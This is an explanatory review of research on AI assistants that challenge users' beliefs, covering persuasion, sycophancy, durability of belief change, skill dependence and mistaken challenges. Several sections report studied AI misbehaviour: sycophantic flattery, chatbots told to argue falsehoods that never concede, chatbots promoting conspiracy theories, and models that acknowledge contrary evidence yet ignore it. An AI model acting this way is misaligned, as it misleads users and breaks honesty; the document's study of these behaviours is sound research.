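People can also discount evidence because of its source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their mind while remaining truthful. Some had first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data slanted towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

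People's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when they saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when they saw the strongest one. The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief altogether from 34% to 22%. People who saw it wrote more and argued more, and afterwards they were somewhat less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again.

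Reading that the chatbot leaned towards their opponents led people to argue with it, but the warning did not backfire. Their views still moved nearly three-quarters as far as everyone else's. A company would consider this conversation a success if it looked only at beliefs, but might not if it looked only at whether people wanted another conversation.

Users may suspect a chatbot of bias without being warned about it. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and sycophantic ones as unbiased. Both had instructions to push in one direction, so people noticed a slant mainly when it went against them. If disagreeing makes an assistant look biased, and people resist assistants that look biased, then an assistant that challenges its users could gradually lose influence over them. But nobody has shown this full sequence in one experiment, and the disagreeable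 chatbots did moderate people's views even though people saw them as biased.

### Which assistant people choose

Leaving is the hardest of the three to study in a paid experiment, so most researchers ask people which chatbot they would rather use. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with each of three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, another stayed neutral and offered several perspectives, and the third pointed out flaws in their reasoning. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the affirming chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call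 its advice objective. In experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng (2025) also found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

Choosing one chatbot over another after a few minutes doesn't show that someone would abandon an assistant. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned more than a thousand people to one of the three styles for 12 conversations over three weeks. People felt more understood by the affirming chatbot and found it more helpful. About 16% of those with a chatbot failed to finish, and the rate did not differ significantly between styles. But participants earned a $10 bonus for completing every session, an incentive that app users rarely have.

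*Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* uses a more realistic measure, which is whether people block an account. Automated accounts followed Twitter users at random. Some appeared to share the user's politics, some to oppose them, and some to be neutral. Blocking is a deliberate act, and these users weren't paid to tolerate the accounts. An equivalent for AI assistants would be to change the default for a random group of users and count how many stop using it. Companies can do this far more easily than university researchers can.

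People also want only so much agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 people talk with a chatbot about decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. With ordinary instructions, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. This rose to 77% when the chatbot was instructed to help the person feel confident in that inclination. People rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance.

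Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already supply about as much validation as users like. If so, companies have little to gain by making assistants more agreeable, but they could still lose users by making them less agreeable. The experiment did not include a chatbot that was less sycophantic than usual, so it did not measure how large that loss would be.

### Content, stance and tone

These preferences conflict less than they seem to with Leung and Urminsky's finding that people rated ChatGPT's broad answers about as useful and relevant as its narrow ones, because the experiments changed different things. An assistant can change an answer's content (which evidence it includes), stance (whether it says the user is right) or tone (how warmly or bluntly it speaks). ChatGPT included more varied content in the broad answers but didn't tell readers they were wrong.

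Other studies also suggest that people tolerate balanced content fairly well. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people talked to a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or gave a balanced account. They described the balanced and reinforcing chatbots similarly, as friendly, responsive and knowledgeable, while some found the opposing one rigid. Users may not notice when an assistant is less agreeable. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people worked on a complex problem with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a much less sycophantic one, and most could not tell them apart. The task was demanding enough to distract them, but many tasks people use assistants for are also that demanding.

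Whether a chatbot affirms people's views seems to matter more than its tone. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three of their chatbots the same instructions about tone, and a majority of people still preferred the one that affirmed their views. The neutral chatbot did not tell people they were wrong either, so avoiding disagreement was not enough to make most people prefer it. The researchers had run its answers through a language model again to remove validating language, which may have removed much of what people enjoy in an ordinary assistant. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment fits this explanation, because validation was what made people enjoy the conversation, though it did little to change their attitudes.

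This suggests that an assistant could encourage the user's question while giving them all the evidence. It might tell the supplement user that checking the research before spending money is sensible, and then report that seven of the ten trials found no effect. But we shouldn't expect the encouragement to make the trials more convincing. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that flattery and validation helped people accept critical information, and found none. The polite chatbot in Cox and colleagues' experiment seemed more persuasive than the direct one, but politeness isn't the same as flattery, and the participants were rating messages about imaginary plans.

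The subject of the conversation could also explain much of the difference. People who asked how age affects mental abilities probably had less at stake than people discussing their own problems, so they may have welcomed a broad answer. None of these experiments varied content, stance and tone separately on the same topic. A useful experiment would show people the same seven unfavourable trials with and without a sentence saying that their hypothesis is probably wrong, then measure what they believe, how they feel about the assistant and whether they come back.

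## How long the effects last and whether the habit spreads

Most of the experiments so far measured people's beliefs within minutes of showing them the evidence. The supplement user might accept that seven of the ten trials found no effect, then buy the pills two months later because the old belief has come back.

A user who sees evidence against a supplement could still doubt it months later. They could also get into the habit of looking for unfavourable trials of the next supplement without being prompted. If the default is always on, a lasting change in belief may be enough, because the assistant will bring up the evidence about the next supplement. A company that wants its assistant to teach people to check their own hypotheses also needs the habit to last and to spread to subjects they never discussed with the assistant.

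### Beliefs that stay changed

The best-known evidence on whether changes in belief last comes from research on conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost immune to facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with the model for three rounds, or about eight minutes. The model had instructions to talk them out of it by answering their evidence. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

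In the first experiment, with 774 people, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation. Belief fell by about 21%, compared with 1% in the control group, and had not recovered after ten days or two months. Even if the 14% of people who skipped the follow-up had fully returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. A second experiment found an immediate effect of 12.3 points but had no such follow-up.

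Most of these people still leaned towards their theory afterwards, since only 27% dropped below the midpoint of the scale (compared with 2% of the control group). Their average belief in 15 other popular conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points, and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. This small change could mean that people had become warier of conspiracy theories without getting any better at checking them.

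The exact figures may shift slightly. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the journal *Science* flagged the paper because the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026 and still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, whose early work made the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, which is more reassuring than a reanalysis of the same data. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extends the finding to another set of theories,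 and *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that it holds even when people think the AI is a human.

Ordinary fact-checks have a worse record. *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (Carey, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and Canada. Fact-checks reduced belief in false claims about the virus, but the effect was gone when the researchers surveyed the same people again, even among those who had seen fact-checks repeatedly. The fact-checks also had little effect on related beliefs.

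One likely reason for the difference is that a fact-check gives everyone the same short text, whereas the chatbot answered each person's own reasons at length. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A conversation tailored to the person's claim reduced their confidence in it more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Evidence seems essential. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. Most worked, but a version in which the chatbot tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence had no effect. These studies compared how far beliefs moved, though, and the method that moves a belief furthest may not have the most lasting effect. Another possible reason for the difference is that people kept hearing false claims about the virus for months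 after reading the fact-check, which would weaken any correction.

This suggests that the effect of an assistant's one-sentence caveat may not last, because the caveat is closer to a fact-check than to a conversation. An assistant that reports all ten trials and then answers the user's objections to the seven unfavourable ones would be closer to what Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested. But their chatbot was trying to persuade people, and nobody knows whether the effect of a neutral summary would last as long.

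A lasting change in belief is only welcome if the evidence was sound. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the original conversations as true. But in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. The chatbots arguing against the theory were not consistently more persuasive than those arguing for it. A later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, so the effect of a mistake need not be permanent if someone notices it and tells the user.

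### Teaching people to check

Researchers have tried to teach the habit itself, usually without AI. The experiments on arguing against one's own view mostly tested people in the same session, but some training studies have followed people for months. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues had people either watch a 30-minute video about several biases or play a computer game about them for an hour. The game put players in situations that tend to produce biased decisions. At the end of each level, it showed them how biased they had been, explained how to do better and gave them practice problems.

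In one problem from a game of this kind, a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients turns out well, and the player has to test whether the honey was responsible. Many people want to bake another cake with honey. The game teaches them to leave out the honey and keep everything else the same, because only that test could show that the honey made no difference.

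The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% in tests 8 or 12 weeks later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. These figures combine several biases, including confirmation bias. Participants also improved on kinds of problems that the training hadn't covered. But they knew they were in a study of decision-making, and a multiple-choice test is an obvious time to remember what they had learned about bias.

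Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that reminder. They offered the game to business students in Paris, who later worked on a case in one of their ordinary classes with no sign that the two were connected. Each student had to decide whether a motor racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. One graph showed the temperature at races where the engine had failed, and on its own it suggested no clear pattern. A separate graph showed the races without failures. Only a student who compared the two would realize that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. (The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.)

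Of the 182 students who had already played the training game, 58.8% chose to race, the worse option, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The trained students were therefore 19% less likely to race. The original article gives the reduction as 29%, which doesn't match its own percentages, but the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the Association for Psychological Science website gives 19%.

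Students chose their own sessions of the training game instead of being assigned at random, and those whose session came after the class served as the comparison group. More diligent students may have signed up for earlier sessions, and the students trained before the class did score slightly higher on a test of careful reasoning. Sellier and colleagues therefore also compared students whose sessions fell just before the class with those whose sessions fell just after, since these two groups should be more alike.

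| Students compared | Raced after training | Raced without training |
|---|---|---|
| All 290 | 58.8% | 72.2% |
| Session within three days of the class (94 students) | 48.0% | 72.7% |
| Within two days (75 students) | 48.0% | 76.0% |
| Within one day (50 students) | 50.0% | 85.7% |

The gap grew as the window narrowed, whereas it should have shrunk if diligence explained the result. This is good evidence that the training worked for at least a few days. The evidence that the effect lasted longer is weaker. Among the 57 students who had played the game six or seven weeks before the class, 63.2% chose to race. That isn't significantly worse than the 56.8% among those who had played more recently, but with so few students, it isn't significantly better than the rate among students with no training either.

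In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more against it (1.23, compared with 1.08). This suggests that they learned something slightly different from a habit of looking for objections. They were also less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the effect, but withdrawing was the right choice for every student, so training that only made students more cautious would also have improved their decisions. A second case, in which racing was the right choice, would have helped to distinguish better judgement from caution.

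Across the wider research, the benefits are smaller. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. On average, training reduced the likelihood of biased answers by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), which would put a typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained students. This average covers many biases besides confirmation bias. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of producing skewed results, and there were some signs that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished, so the true benefit may well be smaller.

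Few researchers have tested whether training to reduce cognitive bias has lasting effects or transfers to new settings. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), a review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, looked for studies that followed people for at least two weeks or tested them in a different setting. Only 12 were good enough to include, and only one of those examined transfer. The effects of most of the training lasted, but the reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to expect better decisions in real life.

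Experts can also improve after training, at least briefly. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied 118 master's students and 71 analysts, who were more than half of the people assessing threats such as floods and terrorism for one European government. Both groups had 40 minutes of training built around the same racing case. Afterwards, they showed less confirmation bias on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. But everyone got the training, so some of the improvement might have come from taking a similar test twice.

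The analysts were less biased than the students even before the training. This was also true outside their field, which surprised the researchers. Years of checking at work may build a habit that spreads to other areas, but people who already have the habit may also be more likely to become risk analysts. The training also made people slightly less likely to think they were less biased than others, but the people whose view of their own bias changed most were not the ones whose reasoning improved most. An assistant could therefore convince users that they are prone to confirmation bias without making them less prone to it.

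### Does the assistant strengthen the habit or replace it?

An assistant that always supplies objections might teach by example. Users would repeatedly see that a claim with three favourable trials can also have seven unfavourable ones, and they might start to wonder on their own which trials are missing. But they might also stop looking, because the assistant always does it for them.

The training research gives some reason to expect the second outcome. The game worked better than the video, and Morewedge and colleagues attribute this to the practice and personal feedback it gave players. A user who reads a list of contrary trials gets neither. The assistant has done the searching, which is the part the user would need to practise.

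*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on dependence. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news photographs with headlines were real or AI-generated. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to steer them to the right answer, and then judged new items without help.

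People were 21 percentage points more accurate on average with the chatbot. When they judged new items without help, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The whole decline came from people taking fakes for real news, as one would expect if they had stopped being suspicious.

The experiment had no group who did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom or a harder set of pictures could have caused some of the decline. When people judged items before that day's conversation, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues think people may have relied on the chatbot or grown tired within each session and then partly recovered. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot damaged people's skills, but better evidence that it didn't teach them much, since they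 showed no measurable improvement after three sessions of watching it check sources and look for flaws in images.

People were poor judges of whether the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes. About a quarter doubted it at first but came to believe it over the four weeks. A company that asks users whether its assistant has made them better thinkers could easily get a flattering but wrong answer.

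Larger experiments on other tasks do include a proper comparison. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments on mathematics and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people did worse without it and gave up sooner. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The amount of reasoning they had still done themselves predicted their later performance better than how often they had asked for help. Students learning to write proofs in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) got better homework scores with AI help but had no clear advantage in the exam.

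In all these tasks, people were later tested on what the AI had helped them do. An assistant that supplies contrary evidence still leaves users to weigh it, so they might keep that skill or even improve it with practice. They seem more likely to lose the ability to notice that evidence is missing and go find it.

The way the assistant helps may matter as much as how often. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse without it, but a version with tutoring safeguards reduced the harm. Rani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a retrospective look at their study's conversations. People tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own after the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, though they did slightly worse while it was helping. When it played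 devil's advocate, they tended to do worse both during and after its help. These are correlations from about 48 observations, only six of which involved a devil's advocate, and the researchers checked some twenty conversational moves, so one or two of the patterns could easily be due to chance. The correlations still favour asking questions over challenging people first as a way of teaching.

People can benefit from an assistant that supplies contrary evidence even if they come to depend on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone looks for contrary evidence on 40% of their hypotheses. They start using an assistant that always supplies it, and their own habit weakens until they check only 20% of the hypotheses they don't bring to the assistant. If they bring it half of their hypotheses, they now see contrary evidence on 60% of the total (all of one half and a fifth of the other).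 They end up worse off only if they bring it fewer than a quarter. This calculation treats all hypotheses as equally important, but the ones people keep to themselves, such as suspicions about a spouse, may be those that most need checking. A weaker habit would also do more harm if people later switched to an assistant that agrees with everything.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies gave people an assistant that routinely supplied contrary evidence, took it away, and then measured whether they still looked for such evidence themselves. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning people to one of four groups for two months. The first group would use an ordinary assistant, and the second would use one that always reports representative evidence. The third would use an assistant that first asks users what evidence might count against their hypothesis, then adds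 what they missed, and gradually leaves more of the work to them. The fourth would research the same kinds of questions without an assistant, the comparison that Rani and colleagues lacked.

Everyone would then investigate new questions with a plain search engine that recorded their searches. As in the Paris study, the researchers would not mention bias or connect the task with the previous two months. They would count how many people searched for evidence against their first guess, and score everyone's final answers for accuracy. First guesses should be right about half the time, so that people could not do well just by doubting everything. Repeating the test two months later would show whether any difference had lasted.

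Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of people who look for contrary evidence would take nearly 400 people in each group. That is expensive but feasible, since Ibrahim and colleagues assigned more than a thousand people to chatbots for three weeks. If people who had used the representative assistant searched less well than those who had used none, the assistant would have weakened their habit. If the two groups searched equally well, the assistant would have neither helped nor harmed their habit, and a company could judge the default by what people believe while using the assistant.

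## When the assistant's challenge is itself mistaken

The more people rely on an assistant to find contrary evidence, the more its mistakes matter. To challenge the supplement user well, the assistant has to recognize that they hold a hypothesis, find real evidence against it, judge how strong that evidence is, and present it in proportion to the rest of the evidence. A mistake at any of these steps can leave someone who was right worse off than if the assistant had only answered the question.

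### How a challenge goes wrong

Someone who asks "Does coffee after lunch harm sleep?" might suspect that it does, hope that it doesn't, or have no view. If the assistant assumes they suspect harm and brings up the three studies that found none, a user who hopes to keep drinking coffee gets the confirmation the default is meant to prevent.

The assistant might also make up its evidence. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told chatbots to argue for particular answers to questions about science, logic and probability, and explicitly allowed them to say false things. OpenAI's GPT-5 said something false in about 5% of conversations when it had to defend a true answer, and in 96% when it had to defend a false one. Nearly half of the errors it made when defending true answers came from a single question, about whether the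 Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size, because GPT-5 kept exaggerating the height of Mount Everest.

An assistant that must always object has to defend a falsehood whenever the user is right, much like an assistant with permission to lie. Better models won't necessarily solve this. When GPT-4.5 had to defend a falsehood, it conceded in 4.6% of conversations. On the same questions, the newer GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations, probably because it is better at following instructions.

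An assistant can also overestimate the strength of real evidence. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions higher than either laypeople or scientists did. According to the paper, models that summarize several studies may also fail to correct for publication bias, which arises when unremarkable results are less likely to be published. An assistant with these weaknesses would give too much weight to a striking study, whether it counted against the user's hypothesis or for it.

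On settled questions, an assistant can mislead people by trying to be fair. Suppose a user says that vaccines don't cause autism. An assistant that has to offer contrary evidence will find little except discredited research. Giving that research as much room as the large studies that found no link would create false balance, making a fringe view look about as credible as an established finding. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that they didn't create false balance when users expressed doubt. This is reassuring about pressure from users, but here the assistant's own instructions would push it toward false balance.

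Telling models not to be sycophantic can make them uncertain about questions they would otherwise answer correctly. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) gave models factual questions together with a user's mistaken belief, then added an instruction not to be sycophantic. In several settings, the instruction made the models less likely to swap a correct answer for the user's wrong one, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning turned off, it also made DeepSeek and Doubao uncertain about more than a fifth of the questions they had answered correctly when the prompt contained the user's mistaken belief but no instruction.

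### Confirmation bias in the models

An assistant investigating a user's hypothesis may itself search in a one-sided way. *Failing to Falsify* tested eleven language models on a version of Wason's number task. Three of these were the same as three others but with a reasoning mode turned on. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 rounds, with one guess and one test per round. Every game began with three numbers that fitted four different rules, including the hidden one.

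All eleven models mostly proposed triplets that fitted their own guess. For every triplet that fitted, they tried between 0.14 and 0.72 that didn't, compared with 1.8 for Wason's most successful students. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those that did more to test their guesses tended to succeed more often.

The researchers then told the models either to think in opposites or to look for both a DAX rule and a MED rule, two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, success rose from 42% to 56% on average across the two instructions. The other five did not clearly benefit. Thinking in opposites raised their average from 19% to 25%, but looking for two rules lowered it from 19% to 13%.

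The hidden rules in this experiment were mostly broad, and a positive test strategy works worst on broad rules. Training can also teach models to think in opposites. After learning from its own examples of this on the number task, one small model solved 60% of the problems from a mathematics competition within six attempts, up from 33%, but a larger version did not improve significantly. Current assistants are much more capable than any of these models, so the exact success rates are out of date.

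Models can also recognize contrary evidence and then ignore it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models one fact at a time about invented things and asked after each whether a conclusion still held. The invented names kept the models from relying on what they already knew. In 17 of 19 comparisons, models responded correctly significantly more often to evidence that supported their current answer than to evidence that defeated it.

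The worst results came from problems about general rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". GPT-5.1 gave up a conclusion defeated by a new fact only 3.5% of the time on these problems. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, yet it changed its answer in only 20% of cases. An assistant that behaved like this could tell a user that a study counts against their hypothesis and then continue as if it didn't.

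More reasoning sometimes helps. On the same problems, Qwen3-32B's gap in accuracy between supporting and defeating evidence fell from 67 percentage points to 1 when it reasoned at length. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, had a gap of 67 points.

### Less sycophantic, more stubborn

Suppose the assistant tells the supplement user about a trial that found no effect, and the user correctly replies that the trial tested a different compound. The assistant should then withdraw its objection. Two papers from 2026 suggest that making assistants less sycophantic can make them worse at withdrawing objections when the user is right.

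In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on four sets of questions. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note supporting the right answer. A good model would ignore the unsupported suggestion and accept the note.

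The researchers then trained the models to resist the suggestion. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1 gave in 32.9 percentage points less often after this training, but it also became 53.7 points less likely to correct a mistake after reading the note. Models gave in less often in 12 of 16 cases, and in 9 of those they also became less willing to accept good evidence by at least one measure, though sometimes only slightly. This trade-off isn't inevitable, because Llama-3.1 improved in both respects on questions about obscure facts. Training models for both goals at once helped, but in 7 of 16 cases they still didn't improve on both.

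Even before this training, all four models were less likely to accept the note when the user presented it as their own opinion. For Llama-3.1, the rate fell from 61% to 54%. A user who knows why the assistant's objection is wrong may therefore do better to cite a source than to explain it in their own words.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in leading commercial models. They asked the models multiple-choice questions, adding a claim that contradicted the model's own answer and attributing it either to the user or to a source they described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Half of the claims were true. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the trustworthy source's answer 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it rejected nearly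 half of the true claims from trustworthy sources even if every claim it adopted from them was true.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tried instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. These made models less willing to defer to users but also less willing to follow trustworthy sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models). In two smaller models, the researchers set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported sycophancy. The models kept most of their general abilities and deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. Agreeing with a user and learning from new information therefore seem to depend partly on the same mechanisms.

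The trade-off may be weaker when models have enough room to finish their reasoning. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a model can't finish reasoning. When it can, the two behaviours separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A company that wants its assistant to challenge people should therefore test whether it can also back down when it is wrong, and should let it finish reasoning in those tests.

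### Does memory bias the assistant?

Remembering past conversations could help an assistant recognize what a user believes, but it could also bias its answers. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. The context from those conversations made four of five models more agreeable, and a short stored profile of the user had the largest effect.

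Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, registered a larger experiment in August 2026, with 1,000 planned participants. Each person first spends five minutes telling an AI interviewer what they think of President Trump's policies on trade and the economy, and whether they expect public approval of each to rise or fall. They then estimate the probability that each approval rating will rise over the next month, with a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. About 390 people can consult an assistant with access to their interview, about 390 can consult one without access, and 200 have no assistant.

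Thaler and Wang expect both the assistant's predictions and people's own final estimates to differ more between optimists and pessimists when the assistant has access to the interviews. For each prediction, they will also generate the one the assistant would have made with the opposite memory setting, which should isolate memory's effect on the model. They planned to finish the intervention by 30 September 2026 but had not published any results by early December.

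The experiment won't test challenges directly. But if the hypothesis is right, an assistant with memory will make different forecasts of the same event depending on who asks, and when it judges whether a user is wrong, it will lean towards what the user already thinks.

### Would users notice?

Users could protect themselves by trusting an assistant less after it has been wrong. In four experiments published in November 2026, Jones and colleagues tested whether they do. People answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the advisor always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person. Some people learned the right answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions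 that the advisor might not always be correct.

The table shows how many people switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation, in the three experiments that included a consistently wrong chatbot.

| People's position before the fifth conversation | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
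| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, being wrong four times in a row did not make the chatbot any less persuasive (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Nearly half of the people who were sure of a correct answer, with an average confidence of 95%, gave it up after talking to a chatbot that had been wrong every time. Feedback helped a lot, but most of the unsure people still followed a chatbot they had just seen make four mistakes, even though people in that group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

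Most users will not get such quick feedback in real life. Someone who stops taking a supplement because of a mistaken objection may never find out whether it was working. Trust can also carry over from one subject to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people worked with an AI on three tasks. Their expectations at the start of a new task depended on their impression of the AI in the previous task, and its actual accuracy in that task had no additional effect.

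The chatbot's mistakes misled more people when it gave reasons. When it gave only its answer, 17% of people who were sure and correct switched to its wrong answer, compared with 42% after a conversation. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting, but people who enjoy thinking hard were.

These numbers are probably close to a worst case. The chatbots had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, whereas an ordinary assistant's errors are accidental and less consistent. Most participants were students with no financial reason to answer correctly, and Jones and colleagues measured their answers immediately after the conversation.

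Being right made people somewhat harder to persuade if they were also confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the results of all four experiments and estimated that, among people who were 90% sure of their answer, an advisor who disagreed would persuade 77% of those who were wrong and 60% of those who were right. Among people who were only 50% sure, the advisor would persuade 83% of those who were wrong and 82% of those who were right. Confident people can be persuaded in other settings too. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) compared 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after an AI recommendation, and found that people changed their minds more when the recommendation contradicted an extreme belief than when they had started with an intermediate one.

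### When a challenge is worth making

An assistant can't avoid every mistaken challenge, so it needs some way of deciding when the risk is worth taking. A challenge helps if it does more good for users who are wrong than harm to users who are right, after allowing for the time it takes:

$$q\,c\,G > (1-q)\,u\,L + t$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the user is wrong, $c$ is the probability that a challenge corrects a user who is wrong, and $G$ is what that user gains. The probability that it unsettles a user who is right is $u$, and $L$ is what that user loses. Everyone pays $t$, the cost of the time spent reading. The two sides are equal when

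$$q = \frac{uL + t}{cG + uL}$$

Suppose a challenge corrects a quarter of the users who are wrong and unsettles one in twenty of those who are right. If correcting a user is a gain of 10 units, unsettling one is a loss of 10, and the time each challenge takes is a loss of 0.2, the break-even point is $0.7/3$, so the assistant should challenge users who have more than about a 23% chance of being wrong. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an everyday assistant. The table uses the same 0.2 loss for time throughout.

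| Situation | $c$ | $u$ | $G$ | $L$ | Break-even chance that the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.25 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 23% |
| Little at stake | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| A lot at stake | 0.25 | 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 17% |
| Abandoning a true belief is especially costly | 0.25 | 0.05 | 10 | 50 | 54% |
| Assistant knows the subject poorly | 0.15 | 0.15 | 10 | 10 | 57% |

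When little is at stake, a challenge is rarely worth the reading time. Higher stakes justify more challenges, but only up to a point, because they also increase the harm of unsettling people who are right. If the gain and the loss are equal, the break-even point never falls below $u/(c+u)$, which is one in six in the starting example. The fourth row might describe a patient who correctly believes that they need a medicine and would become seriously ill without it. The assistant should be fairly sure that such a belief is wrong before objecting to it.

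A user's expertise matters mainly because it changes how likely they are to be wrong. If a pharmacologist is wrong about one in ten claims of a certain kind, and a layperson about four in ten, the assistant in the starting example would be justified in challenging only the layperson. The assistant's expertise matters at least as much. In the last row, the assistant is as likely to unsettle a user who is right as to correct one who is wrong, so it should object only if the user is probably wrong.

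With the same stakes and time cost as the starting example, the estimates from Jones and colleagues for people who were 90% sure ($c = 0.77$ and $u = 0.60$) give a break-even point of 45%. Their chatbots corrected far more people than the one in the starting example, but should challenge less often because they also misled so many people who were right. A company that makes its assistant more persuasive, without making it better at telling who is wrong, may need to make it object less often.

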